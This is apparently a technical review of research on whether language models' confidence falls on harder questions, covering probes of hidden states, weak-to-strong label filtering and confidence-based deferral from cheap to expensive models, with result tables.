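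Whether a model's confidence falls on harder questions can also depend on how researchers ask for it. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave GPT-4o 100 factual questions from each of two sets. When it answered each question and stated its confidence at the same time, its accuracy fell from 74% on the easier set to 31% on the harder one, but its confidence rose from 77% to 87%. They then asked it to estimate, without answering, how many questions in a batch it would get right. Its estimates averaged 75% on the easier set, where it got 74% right, and 25% on the harder set, where it got 36% right.

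GPT-4o evidently had information about difficulty that the usual request didn't bring out. But an estimate for a whole batch doesn't show which questions are hard. The method also worked less well on the other two models in the study, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet, whose confidence stayed fairly flat.

### Why the choice of signal matters

Bao and colleagues compared several signals on the same 500 problems from each of two competition maths sets. The table shows how strongly each signal correlated with population difficulty. A positive number means that a model was less certain on problems that more of the other models got wrong. The last two columns average over both sets.

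| Signal | HARP | E2H-AMC | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement across rewordings | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.486 | 0.179 |
| Entropy over repeated samples | 0.509 | 0.508 | 0.437 | 0.138 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.236 | 0.262 | 0.142 | 0.164 |

The results for the first two signals come from four models per set, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and those for token entropy come from eight. The correlations for stated percentages were in between, at 0.386 on HARP and 0.293 on E2H-AMC. For a single model, the conclusion can depend on which signal is measured. With Microsoft's Phi-4 on HARP, the correlation was 0.560 for rewordings and 0.027 for token entropy, so a researcher who measured only token entropy would conclude that Phi-4's confidence was unrelated to difficulty.

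Token entropy does badly partly because most tokens in a written solution have little to do with whether it succeeds. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens, five of which are decisive, and the other 495 have an average entropy of 0.2. The mean entropy is 0.205 if the model splits its probability evenly between two options at each decisive token, and 0.198 if it is certain at all five. Ordinary differences in wording between problems could easily hide a gap that small.

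Using only the probability of the final answer avoids this dilution, but Michael and colleagues point out that once a model has written that the answer should be C, it is very likely to choose C, however doubtful its reasoning was. Having the model repeat the whole solution gives it a chance to go wrong at any step. Neither the dilution nor the near-certain final answer is a problem for a classifier that outputs a label without written reasoning, like the weak models in Shin and colleagues' experiments. The poor results for token entropy are therefore not evidence against using the largest class probability in that setting.

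*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) checked factual claims in biographies written by two models. It found that agreement among samples was a poor substitute for stated confidence because separate samples often repeated the same error. A model may make a different mistake each time it attempts a maths problem that is too hard for it, but give the same wrong birthplace in every sample.

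Disagreement across rewordings tracks a problem's difficulty as well as the model's errors, since it correlates with difficulty even among right answers. The correlation is much weaker among wrong answers, so a model's confidence in a wrong answer is a poor guide to whether most other models could solve the problem. Part of the drop is probably statistical, because the problems a model gets wrong tend to be the harder ones, so their difficulty varies less.

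Outside maths, Bao and colleagues tested Phi-4, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS-120B on reading comprehension, logical deduction and MMLU. Disagreement across rewordings still rose with difficulty in every case, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.48. Token entropy sometimes fell as difficulty rose.

### Difficulty ratings and a misleading passage

Akimitsu tested more recent models, including Qwen3.7 Max, on the economics exam. In a separate request, the 38 models rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The correlation between these ratings and accuracy was only −0.185. The ratings separated the hardest problems from the others but hardly ranked the rest. Accuracy was 67% on the quarter of problems rated easiest, 68% on the next quarter, 59% on the third and 38% on the quarter rated hardest.

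Pooling the models may make the ratings look worse than they are. If a strong model rates most problems around 7 and a weak one rates them around 4, the overall correlation will be weak even if each model ranks the problems well.

The irrelevant passage cut the models' accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. If the models had noticed the problems becoming harder for them, their difficulty ratings should have risen. Instead, the ratings fell by 0.18 points on average, though that drop could be chance (p = 0.071).

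Akimitsu also had each model answer every version five times. In the five models without a reasoning mode, the passage cut accuracy from 44% to 30%, yet their answers became slightly more consistent from one attempt to the next. In the 17 models that reason by default, accuracy fell from 67% to 55% and consistency fell slightly. Both changes in consistency were under 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Akimitsu had set the randomness in the models' output to zero where possible, which leaves little variation to measure. Still, anyone using agreement between attempts as a confidence signal would have missed the drop in accuracy in the models without a reasoning mode. The passage seems to have misled them into giving the same wrong answer each time.

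### Are smaller models more overconfident on hard questions?

Smaller models are usually more overconfident than larger ones on hard questions, but they tend to be more overconfident on ordinary questions too. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared 12 models, from a Llama with 3 billion parameters to leading commercial models. The table shows average stated confidence minus accuracy for some of them.

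| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | −0.03 | 0.20 |
| GPT | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 30B, reasoning | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 30B, instruct | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 4B, reasoning | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 4B, instruct | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3B | 0.37 | 0.53 |

Overconfidence was higher on hard tasks than on standard ones for all 12 models. The average increase was 0.17 for the four models with 14 billion parameters or fewer and 0.24 for the other eight. The small models' increase may have been smaller because they had less accuracy to lose, so it doesn't show that their confidence responded better to difficulty. Much of their overconfidence on hard tasks was already present on standard ones. Subtracting a constant from their confidence would remove that part without making confidence any better at ranking questions.

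Reasoning seems to matter more than size in this comparison. The 4B reasoning version of Qwen was less overconfident on hard tasks than the 30B version without reasoning.

Two other papers also describe small models as overconfident. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which large models were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, while smaller models were overconfident throughout. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports that code models with under 8 billion parameters generally overestimated their performance. Neither result shows how far small models' confidence falls on harder questions, since a model can be overconfident at every difficulty and still be much less confident on hard questions than on easy ones.

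### What hidden states contain before the answer

When a model reads a question, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can train a probe, usually a simple linear model, to predict the question's difficulty from these numbers before the model writes anything. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain information about difficulty, whether or not the model's stated confidence reflects it.

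In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues trained probes on E2H-AMC, which includes difficulty scores based on students' results. One set predicted those scores, and another predicted how often the model itself would succeed over repeated attempts. As a baseline, the researchers made the same predictions from weighted word counts alone. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual values.

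| Model | Human difficulty: probe | Human difficulty: word counts | Own success: probe | Own success: word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Even the 1.5B model's hidden states contained a good estimate of which problems students find hard. Much of that estimate may come from vocabulary and topic, since word counts alone reached 0.72. A model's own success was harder to predict, especially when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. The researchers suggest that the signal is still present but harder for a linear probe to read, because a nonlinear probe did better after long reasoning when they predicted the result of a majority vote instead of the success rate. But GPT-OSS-20B also fails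 less often with more reasoning, and they estimated its success rate from only five attempts per problem, so noise could explain some of the drop in predictability.

Probes didn't always beat simple baselines. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe predicted success on a single attempt with an average AUROC of 0.68 across three maths sets, compared with 0.73 for question length alone. The probe was better than question length at predicting the success of a majority vote over five attempts, with 0.85 against 0.69.

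Models also seem to represent difficulty similarly. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), probes on four models ranked problems almost identically, with pairwise correlations of at least 0.926. Surface features of the text explained about half of the variation in the probes' predictions. When the researchers shifted one model's hidden states in the direction that the probe associated with difficulty, the probe's readings in later layers changed, but the length of the model's reasoning didn't. A probe can evidently find information that the model doesn't use, at least to determine how long it reasons.

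*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried to separate a question's difficulty from signals of how the model's attempt is going. After 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, a probe of its hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. However, the test included only 45 wrong answers. On a second set of questions, features of the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states did. The hidden states still helped to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which the predictor that Bulut reconstructed did not.

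Probes may work better in larger models, but the evidence is hard to interpret. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), a probe's Brier score improved from 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.121 for Qwen3-14B. Brier scores also tend to improve when a model gets more questions right, even if the confidence is the same for every question. A constant confidence of 0.8 scores 0.16 for a model that is right 80% of the time, and a constant 0.9 scores 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time.

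### Self-knowledge or difficulty common to all models?

A signal that predicts a model's errors may contain no information specific to that model, because models tend to fail on the same questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On average, two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems.

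The researchers trained probes to predict a model's errors either from its own hidden states or from another model's, for example predicting Llama's errors from Gemma's states. Over all the test questions, a model's own states gave no consistent advantage. The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states predicted its errors slightly better, with an AUROC advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 on TriviaQA. In maths, they had no advantage, and on one set of school problems another model's states were usually better. A follow-up with the larger Qwen3-32B gave broadly similar results.

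This comparison favours a model's own states. Where Llama and Gemma disagree, Gemma is right exactly when Llama is wrong, so any information in Gemma's states about whether Gemma is right pushes predictions about Llama in the wrong direction. The advantage on factual questions still suggests that hidden states contain something specific to each model, but the advantage would probably be smaller on questions not selected for disagreement.

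The difference between facts and maths makes sense because whether a model remembers a particular fact depends partly on its own training, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends more on its structure, which any model reading the problem can partly represent. Ashuach and colleagues also found that the advantage for facts grew in deeper layers, where earlier work suggests that models retrieve facts.

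*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a similar lack of self-knowledge in models' descriptions of themselves. The descriptions were stable when the researchers asked again, but they fitted other models about as well as the model that gave them. This is only indirect evidence about confidence, since the study covered more than whether a particular answer is right.

If a weak model's confidence mostly reflects how hard a question is for models in general, it will fall on hard questions, but many of those will also be hard for a stronger model. Identifying the questions that only the weak model would get wrong requires information about how the two models differ.

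### How much of this concerns missing features

Most of this evidence is about questions that are hard for models in general. LifeEval's hardest questions are hard for every model, and Bao and colleagues' hardest problems are the ones that most models miss. None of the studies removed a feature from a model's training or compared inputs with and without an easy cue, so none directly tests whether confidence falls when a feature is missing.

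Three results come closer. On the LSAT puzzles, which stronger models could solve, the confidence of the Llama models and GPT-4o barely fell. The passage in Akimitsu's exam made models less accurate without making them rate the problems as harder. These results suggest that confidence can stay high on questions that a stronger model could answer or that contain a misleading cue. Ashuach and colleagues' results are more encouraging. They suggest that hidden states contain a weak signal of whether the model knows a fact, and a fact that a model never learned is a natural example of a missing feature.

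The models in these studies also differ from the weak models in weak-to-strong training. Most of them answered prompts in their own words, whereas Shin and colleagues trained a small model on a single task and used its largest class probability as its confidence. Such a model learns from labelled examples how often its cues fail, so its confidence could respond better to a missing cue than a chat model's stated percentage does.

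Newer models may behave differently too. Michael and colleagues tested no models released after 2025, and their weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, dates from 2024. Akimitsu tested more recent models but collected difficulty ratings rather than confidence in their answers. The most important gap in the evidence is small models that reason before answering, because the 4B reasoning version of Qwen was much less overconfident than the version without reasoning.

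## What happens when decisions rest on a weak model's confidence?

When engineers use a weak model's confidence to choose training labels or to decide when to call a stronger model, the results indirectly test that confidence. If a strong model learns more from the confident labels, those labels were probably right more often, but the rejected inputs weren't necessarily hard. If calling the stronger model on low-confidence inputs raises accuracy, it probably does better than the weak model on those inputs. But the gain has to be larger than the gain from sending the same number of randomly chosen inputs to the stronger model, which also raises accuracy when that model is better on average.

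### Keeping the answers that samples agree on

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a weak model write ten solutions to each maths problem. They used the most common answer as the label and the share of solutions that reached it as the confidence. They then fine-tuned the strong model on the problems whose confidence met a threshold, such as 70%.

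Filtering labels by agreement worked well. When Llama 3 8B labelled GSM8K's school maths problems for Llama 3 70B, the strong model recovered 7% of the performance gap without the filter and 99% with it. The gap was less than six percentage points, so accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.3%. With two DeepSeek models, whose gap was much wider, recovery rose from 51% to 83%. Stricter thresholds also steadily raised the share of correct labels, so agreement tracked correctness.

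The filter also changed the mix of problems given to the strong model. As Shi and colleagues raised the threshold on MATH, the average human-assigned level of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 out of 5, and the share from counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. This is more direct evidence than the strong model's scores that agreement is lower on harder problems, but a change in the average doesn't show how reliably agreement identifies a particular hard problem.

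Past a certain point, a stricter filter made the strong model worse. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the loss of hard and varied problems, but a stricter filter also leaves fewer problems to train on. The drop in accuracy was sometimes tiny. On GSM8K, Llama's accuracy fell from 80.28% to 80.06% when the threshold rose from 70% to 80%, a difference of three test questions.

A second round of training gives better evidence about the problems that the filter rejected. The strong model, fine-tuned on the confident labels, answered those problems. The researchers added the answers on which its own samples agreed and trained a fresh copy of the strong model on the larger set. On GSM8K, this raised Llama's accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points, depending on the threshold used in the first round. Adding all of the new answers without a filter lowered accuracy or left it unchanged. The strong model could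 therefore probably solve some of the problems that the weak model was unsure about, while neither model could solve the others. The weak model's agreement score did not separate these two groups.

### Predicting which labels are right

Uzunoğlu and colleagues selected labels using the network they had trained on the weak model's activations, instead of using confidence. With Qwen3-0.6B as the weak model, the network's AUROC for telling correct labels from incorrect ones averaged 0.92 on five multiple-choice tests. It was 0.91 on chess puzzles and between 0.81 and 0.84 on maths.

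The multiple-choice figure may be inflated. The network trained on about 100,000 questions from MMLU's training data, which probably includes questions from older tests such as ARC and OpenBookQA, so it may have trained on some of the questions whose answers it later scored. Its AUROC was 0.997 or higher on those two tests, but 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. This overlap is a more likely explanation for the AUROC of 1.000 on OpenBookQA than that a very small model's activations reveal every one of its mistakes. It would also inflate the results of the strong models trained on the network's selections. The chess results don't have this problem, because the researchers used separate puzzles for training the network and for selecting labels.

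In a test on chess puzzles, the network's AUROC was 0.956 when it read the activations after the weak model had written its move, but 0.744 when it read them at the end of the question. The network can evidently identify some risky puzzles before the model answers, but most of its information concerns the answer. Both kinds of information help to filter labels, but someone looking for hard inputs mainly needs information about the puzzle.

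The table shows the share of test puzzles that students of four sizes solved after training on different selections. Qwen3-0.6B supplied the weak labels.

| Training data | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, weak labels | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Random puzzles with the network's mix of ratings, weak labels | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Weak labels with the highest probability | 23.0 | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |
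| Weak labels the network trusted most | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| The network's puzzles, correct labels | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
| Random puzzles, correct labels | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

The third row shows why a student's score is a poor measure of how useful the weak model's confidence is. Selection depended only on the weak model, so all four students learned from the same confident labels. Compared with random labels, these raised the 4B student's score by almost ten points and slightly lowered the 14B student's. A researcher who tested only one of these two students would have concluded that the weak model's confidence was either excellent or useless, depending on the student.

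Selecting by the network's scores also produced easier puzzles, as measured by their Lichess ratings, than selecting at random or by the weak model's confidence. If the weak model's confidence had followed human difficulty as closely as the network's scores did, selecting by confidence should have produced a similar shift toward easier puzzles. But the ratings are only a rough guide to how hard the first move is.

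The second row tests whether easy puzzles are better training material regardless of their labels. The researchers grouped the puzzles by rating and drew at random from each group to match the mix of ratings in the network's selection. This gave the 1.7B student most of the network's advantage, with 24.8% compared with 22.1% for ordinary random selection and 25.4% for the network's selection. The 14B student did worse than with ordinary random selection, at 35.9% compared with 38.1%. So easier puzzles alone can't explain why the network's selection helped the larger students.

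Correct labels don't fully explain it either. About 95% of the labels the network selected were right, and replacing the rest with the official answers made the students slightly worse. Chess engine analysis suggests that many of the "wrong" moves were at least as good as the official ones. With correct labels throughout, the 14B student scored 43.6% when trained on the network's puzzles and 39.9% when trained on random ones, so something else about the chosen puzzles apparently helped it. The 4B and 8B students did slightly better with the random puzzles.

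Selecting labels by a weak model's confidence can also make the student worse. When Gemma 3 1B labelled MATH problems for Llama 3.1 8B, the student scored 45.8% before training. Training on randomly chosen labels lowered its score to 43.0%, and training on the labels to which Gemma gave the highest probability lowered it to 41.3%. Selecting by Gemma's stated confidence lowered it less, to 44.2%. The network's selection raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% that correct labels produced.

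The network has to be trained on correct answers from tasks in the same format as those it will be used on. On chess, its AUROC was 0.76 with 100 labelled examples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. A network trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions scored 0.556, barely better than guessing. The confidence rules it was compared with used no correct answers, except for one that showed the weak model five worked examples. Engineers with thousands of labelled questions could also train the strong model on them directly, so the fairest comparison would give both methods the same labels.

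The P(IK) classifier in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also needs correct answers, but it estimates what the strong model knows rather than what the weak model knows. When the strong model probably knows the answer, it trains on its own answer instead of the weak label. With Qwen 1.8B as the weak model and Qwen 14B as the strong one, the full method recovered 45% of the performance gap on CosmosQA, a reading test. Without the classifier, it recovered 21%. On SciQ the difference was smaller, 71% against 63%. Whether to use a weak label depends on both models, so the weak model's confidence isn't enough to decide.

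### When should a weak model pass an input on?

The usual deferral rule keeps the weak model's answer if its confidence is at or above a threshold and calls the stronger model otherwise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, work out where the threshold should be. Let p be the weak model's confidence and η(p) the share of answers with that confidence that are right. Keeping an answer has an expected loss of 1 − η(p). Deferring has a loss of

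L = r + λc,

where r is the stronger model's error rate, c is the cost of calling it, and λ converts cost into errors. Keeping the answer is better when η(p) is at least 1 − L. If the weak model is calibrated, η(p) = p, so the threshold for its confidence is simply 1 − L. For example, if the stronger model is wrong 10% of the time and a call is worth five percentage points of accuracy, the weak model should keep answers with confidence of 0.85 or more.

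If the weak model isn't calibrated, the rule makes some wrong choices, but Zhang and colleagues prove that the average extra loss is no larger than the average gap between p and η(p). The rule chooses wrongly only when p and η(p) are on opposite sides of the threshold, and each mistake adds a loss equal to the distance from η(p) to the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.85, the confidence p is 0.90 and the true accuracy η(p) is 0.80, keeping the answer gives a loss 0.05 higher than deferring would, which is less than the gap of 0.10 between p and η(p).

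The bound is reassuring about calibration but doesn't show that deferral is working well, because it compares the rule with an ideal one that knows η(p) but still can't distinguish inputs with the same confidence. In case B, the earlier example with a misleading cue, 700 easy and 300 hard inputs all have a confidence of 0.815. Suppose the stronger model is always right and each call to it adds 0.1 to the loss, which puts the threshold at 0.9. The rule defers all 1,000 inputs, as the ideal rule would, for an average loss of 0.1. A rule that could recognize the hard inputs would defer only those, for an average loss of 0.065.

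The proof also assumes that the stronger model's error rate is the same at every level of the weak model's confidence. This is often false, because models tend to fail on the same inputs. The ideal rule would compare the two models' chances of being right on each input and defer when the expected gain justifies running the stronger model. Jitkrittum and colleagues studied this problem in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023). According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the weak model's confidence suffices only if it is related both to whether the weak model's answer is right and to whether the stronger model can correct that answer.

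Zhang and colleagues set their threshold at the stronger model's average accuracy. On six multiple-choice tests with Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 4 26B, their system skipped the larger model on about 47% of the questions. It averaged 70.4% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for the larger model alone. Part of that gain may come from the system's ability to combine both models' outputs on the questions it defers.

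### A cheap judge and an expensive one

The most detailed test of deferral uses language models as judges of other models' answers. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. The stronger judge was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which cost 277 times as much. JEV judged the quality of chat replies about as well as GPT-6, but on logic puzzles JEV was right 68% of the time and GPT-6 was right 96% of the time. JEV therefore fits the definition of a weak model when the judge has to work out the answer, but not when the text makes the verdict fairly plain.

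For most of the comparisons, the judges had to pick the better of two answers. The researchers showed JEV each pair in both orders, averaged the probabilities, and used the larger one as its confidence. They chose a threshold of 0.9 on a small set of pairs and then tested it on 1,610 others:

| Test pairs | JEV alone | With deferral | GPT-6 alone | Share deferred | Share of JEV's errors deferred |
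|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, mostly ordinary preferences (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 82% |
| JudgeBench, difficult reasoning and knowledge (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 90% |

JEV's confidence fell below the threshold far more often on JudgeBench than on the other benchmark, and it also lacked the necessary skills more often there. Deferral closed nearly all of the gap to GPT-6 on JudgeBench. These results are some evidence that confidence falls when a capability is missing, although the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

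Deferring inputs based on confidence also did better than deferring them at random. On a larger set of 4,850 judgments, a confidence threshold of 0.9 gave 90.2% accuracy at about a third of GPT-6's cost, while random deferral at the same cost gave 89.0%.

GPT-6 was right on 94% of the judgments JEV would have kept but on only 75% of those JEV was unsure about and would have deferred, so its error rate was more than four times as high on the deferred judgments. JEV was right on 68% of the deferred judgments. The assumption behind Zhang and colleagues' bound clearly doesn't hold here. Many of the deferred inputs were hard for both judges, and some had wrong labels.

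### Which hard inputs benefit from a stronger model?

Li and colleagues also measured difficulty independently of the two judges, by counting how many of 13 other language models got each item wrong. JEV and GPT-6 both scored nearly 100% on items that all 13 models got right, and both scored 9.6% on items that at least ten got wrong, many of which had questionable labels. GPT-6 did better only on the items in between, leading by 13 points where three to five of the other models failed and by 15 points where six to nine did. Bao and colleagues likewise found that a stronger model helps most at intermediate difficulty.

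This complicates the case for using population difficulty to judge a deferral signal. A signal that tracked population difficulty perfectly would give the lowest confidence to the items that almost every model fails, where calling GPT-6 did not help. With a limited budget, the first calls would go to the wrong inputs. The capability gap described earlier, where a strong model is right and a weak one is wrong, is a better target for deferral.

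Burleigh compared how well three model families judged students' understanding of maths problems, and the results also show how much depends on the second model. The table shows each family's results at its chosen threshold. Kappa measures agreement with the human raters beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Family | Share deferred | Small model's kappa on deferred decisions | Large model's kappa on the same decisions | Overall kappa compared with the large model alone | Cost saved |
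|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 7% | 0.21 | 0.47 | −0.017 | 76% |
| GPT | 47% | 0.50 | 0.67 | −0.007 | 49% |
| Gemini | 13% | 0.25 | 0.51 | −0.026 | 81% |

In all three model families, the small model did worse on the decisions it deferred than on those it kept, and the large model did better than the small one on the deferred decisions. But even the large models agreed only moderately with the human raters on these decisions, some of which were probably ambiguous rather than difficult. The raters took longer over decisions on which the small models were less confident. The Spearman correlation between confidence and rating time was −0.43 for Claude Haiku, −0.27 for GPT-5.4-nano and −0.18 for Gemini Flash-Lite. Haiku's correctness AUROC fell from 0.876 to 0.620 on decisions where the raters disagreed.

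The GPT pair lost the least agreement even though GPT-5.4-nano's correctness AUROC was well below Haiku's. It did so by deferring almost half of the decisions. A deferral system can thus match the large model with a mediocre signal if its owner pays for more calls. This option wasn't available for the Gemini pair because Flash-Lite's three percentages left few thresholds to choose from. That pair's loss of agreement was too large to put down to chance.

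### Setting the threshold from a few labels

A threshold that works on one set of inputs can fail on another. Li and colleagues also tried GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge and chose a confidence threshold of 0.7 based on 96 pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench. On new pairs, deferral scored 0.8 points higher than the stronger judge alone on RewardBench but 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench, where too few pairs were deferred to the stronger judge.

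They had chosen this threshold with a rule that allowed deferral to lose no more than two points of accuracy in the sample. A safer rule allows for sampling error. For each labelled item, let d be 1 if only the deferral system is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. The rule accepts a threshold if

mean(d) − 1.645 s/√n ≥ −0.02,

where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of labels. With 100 labels, a single loss and no gains gives −0.01 − 0.016 = −0.026, which fails. The rule therefore tends to choose high thresholds. The researchers estimate that a threshold chosen this way has roughly a 5% chance of costing more than two points of accuracy, compared with about 45% under the first rule.

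They then ran this rule on two new collections of pairs, with 100 labels for each. The rule and GPT-6 alone both scored 90.2% on the 570 test pairs. But the rule deferred 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost, because JEV was much weaker than GPT-6 on these tasks.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues apply a similar idea to label selection. They accept a trust threshold if the share of wrong labels in a test sample, plus a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2n), stays below a limit. Here n is the number of sampled labels above the threshold, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With a limit of 10% and δ = 0.05, a threshold needs at least 150 sampled labels if none are wrong, or about 600 if 5% are wrong. In their example, the chosen threshold kept 16% of the available labels. The margin doesn't account for picking the best of many thresholds, so the guarantee is somewhat optimistic.

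These rules make even a bad signal safe to use. When confidence is uninformative, they defer almost everything or keep very few labels. Savings at a fixed accuracy are therefore a better measure of the signal than accuracy is. When Li and colleagues replaced JEV with GPT-4.1 mini as the first judge, the system's accuracy stayed within a point of GPT-6's. On JudgeBench, however, the system deferred 92% of the pairs and cost 98% as much as GPT-6 alone.

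### Unsure or misled

JEV's confidence was least useful on answers written to mislead it. RM-Bench, another test of judges, presents the same good and bad answers in plainer and more elaborate styles, varying only a superficial cue. This comes close to the edited-input design described earlier. A pair counts as easy if the better answer is the more elaborate one and hard if the worse answer is.

| Pairs | JEV's correctness AUROC |
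|---|---|
| Better answer more elaborate | 0.870 |
| Both answers in the same style | 0.839 |
| Worse answer more elaborate | 0.764 |

When its confidence was 0.9 or more, JEV was wrong on 1.5% of the easy pairs and 7.9% of the hard ones. GPT-6's accuracy hardly depended on style. Judging the hard pairs therefore required a feature that GPT-6 could use more reliably than JEV, and those pairs contained a cue that pointed JEV to the wrong answer. Li and colleagues conclude that deferral works well where the first model is competent but uncertain, and poorly where it is "confidently misled". This is what the argument about misleading cues predicts.

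The failure was only partial, unlike in case B. JEV's confidence was below 0.9 on 52% of the hard pairs, and only about a sixth of its errors on those pairs had confidence above that level. Its confidence must have partly reflected the chance that the elaborate answer was wrong. Deferring at a threshold of 0.9 would have left the system one point behind GPT-6 on these pairs. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would have closed that gap but required deferring 76% of the pairs.

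JEV's confidence did not distinguish its correct judgments from its errors on a different task, judging whether general replies contained false statements without reference text. JEV was right on 53.5% of 200 replies, its average confidence was 0.91, and its correctness AUROC was 0.498. Deferring to GPT-5.4 could hardly have helped, since that model was right on 56% and was even more confident. Neither judge could look up the facts. The human labels may also have been unreliable, so this result is weaker evidence about missing features than the RM-Bench result.

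Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested JEV and four similar models on several kinds of error in AI-written text. The models' average correctness AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.73. AUROC was lowest for instruction violations, averaging 0.64 across the models. Some models also missed most errors of a particular kind. For example, JEV missed 81% of the contradictions in one set of step-by-step solutions.

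These researchers reversed the usual order of deferral. For each kind of error, the most accurate of the cheap models judged first and passed its least confident cases to less accurate ones. This still improved balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on texts with and without the error, by 1.9 to 3.3 points for three kinds of error: false facts, invented facts, and conflicts with a source text. (They picked the best deferral rates on the test data, but choosing the rates on separate data cost at most about half a point.)

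A gain from deferral doesn't show that the deferred inputs needed a stronger model. If the first model is nearly guessing on some inputs, deferring them to a model that is worse overall can still help, provided that model does better on those inputs.

Passing cases to other cheap models gained nothing for logical contradictions and only 0.7 points for violated instructions. On both, the first model was well behind GPT-6 Sol, the larger model in the comparison. Liu and colleagues didn't try deferring to GPT-6 Sol, but JEV's results on JudgeBench suggest that this might have worked, since deferring to a reasoning model closed most of the gap there. A better experiment would send the same low-confidence inputs to both another weak model and a strong one. If only the strong model improved on the first answers, that would be much better evidence that the first model lacked something the inputs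 required.
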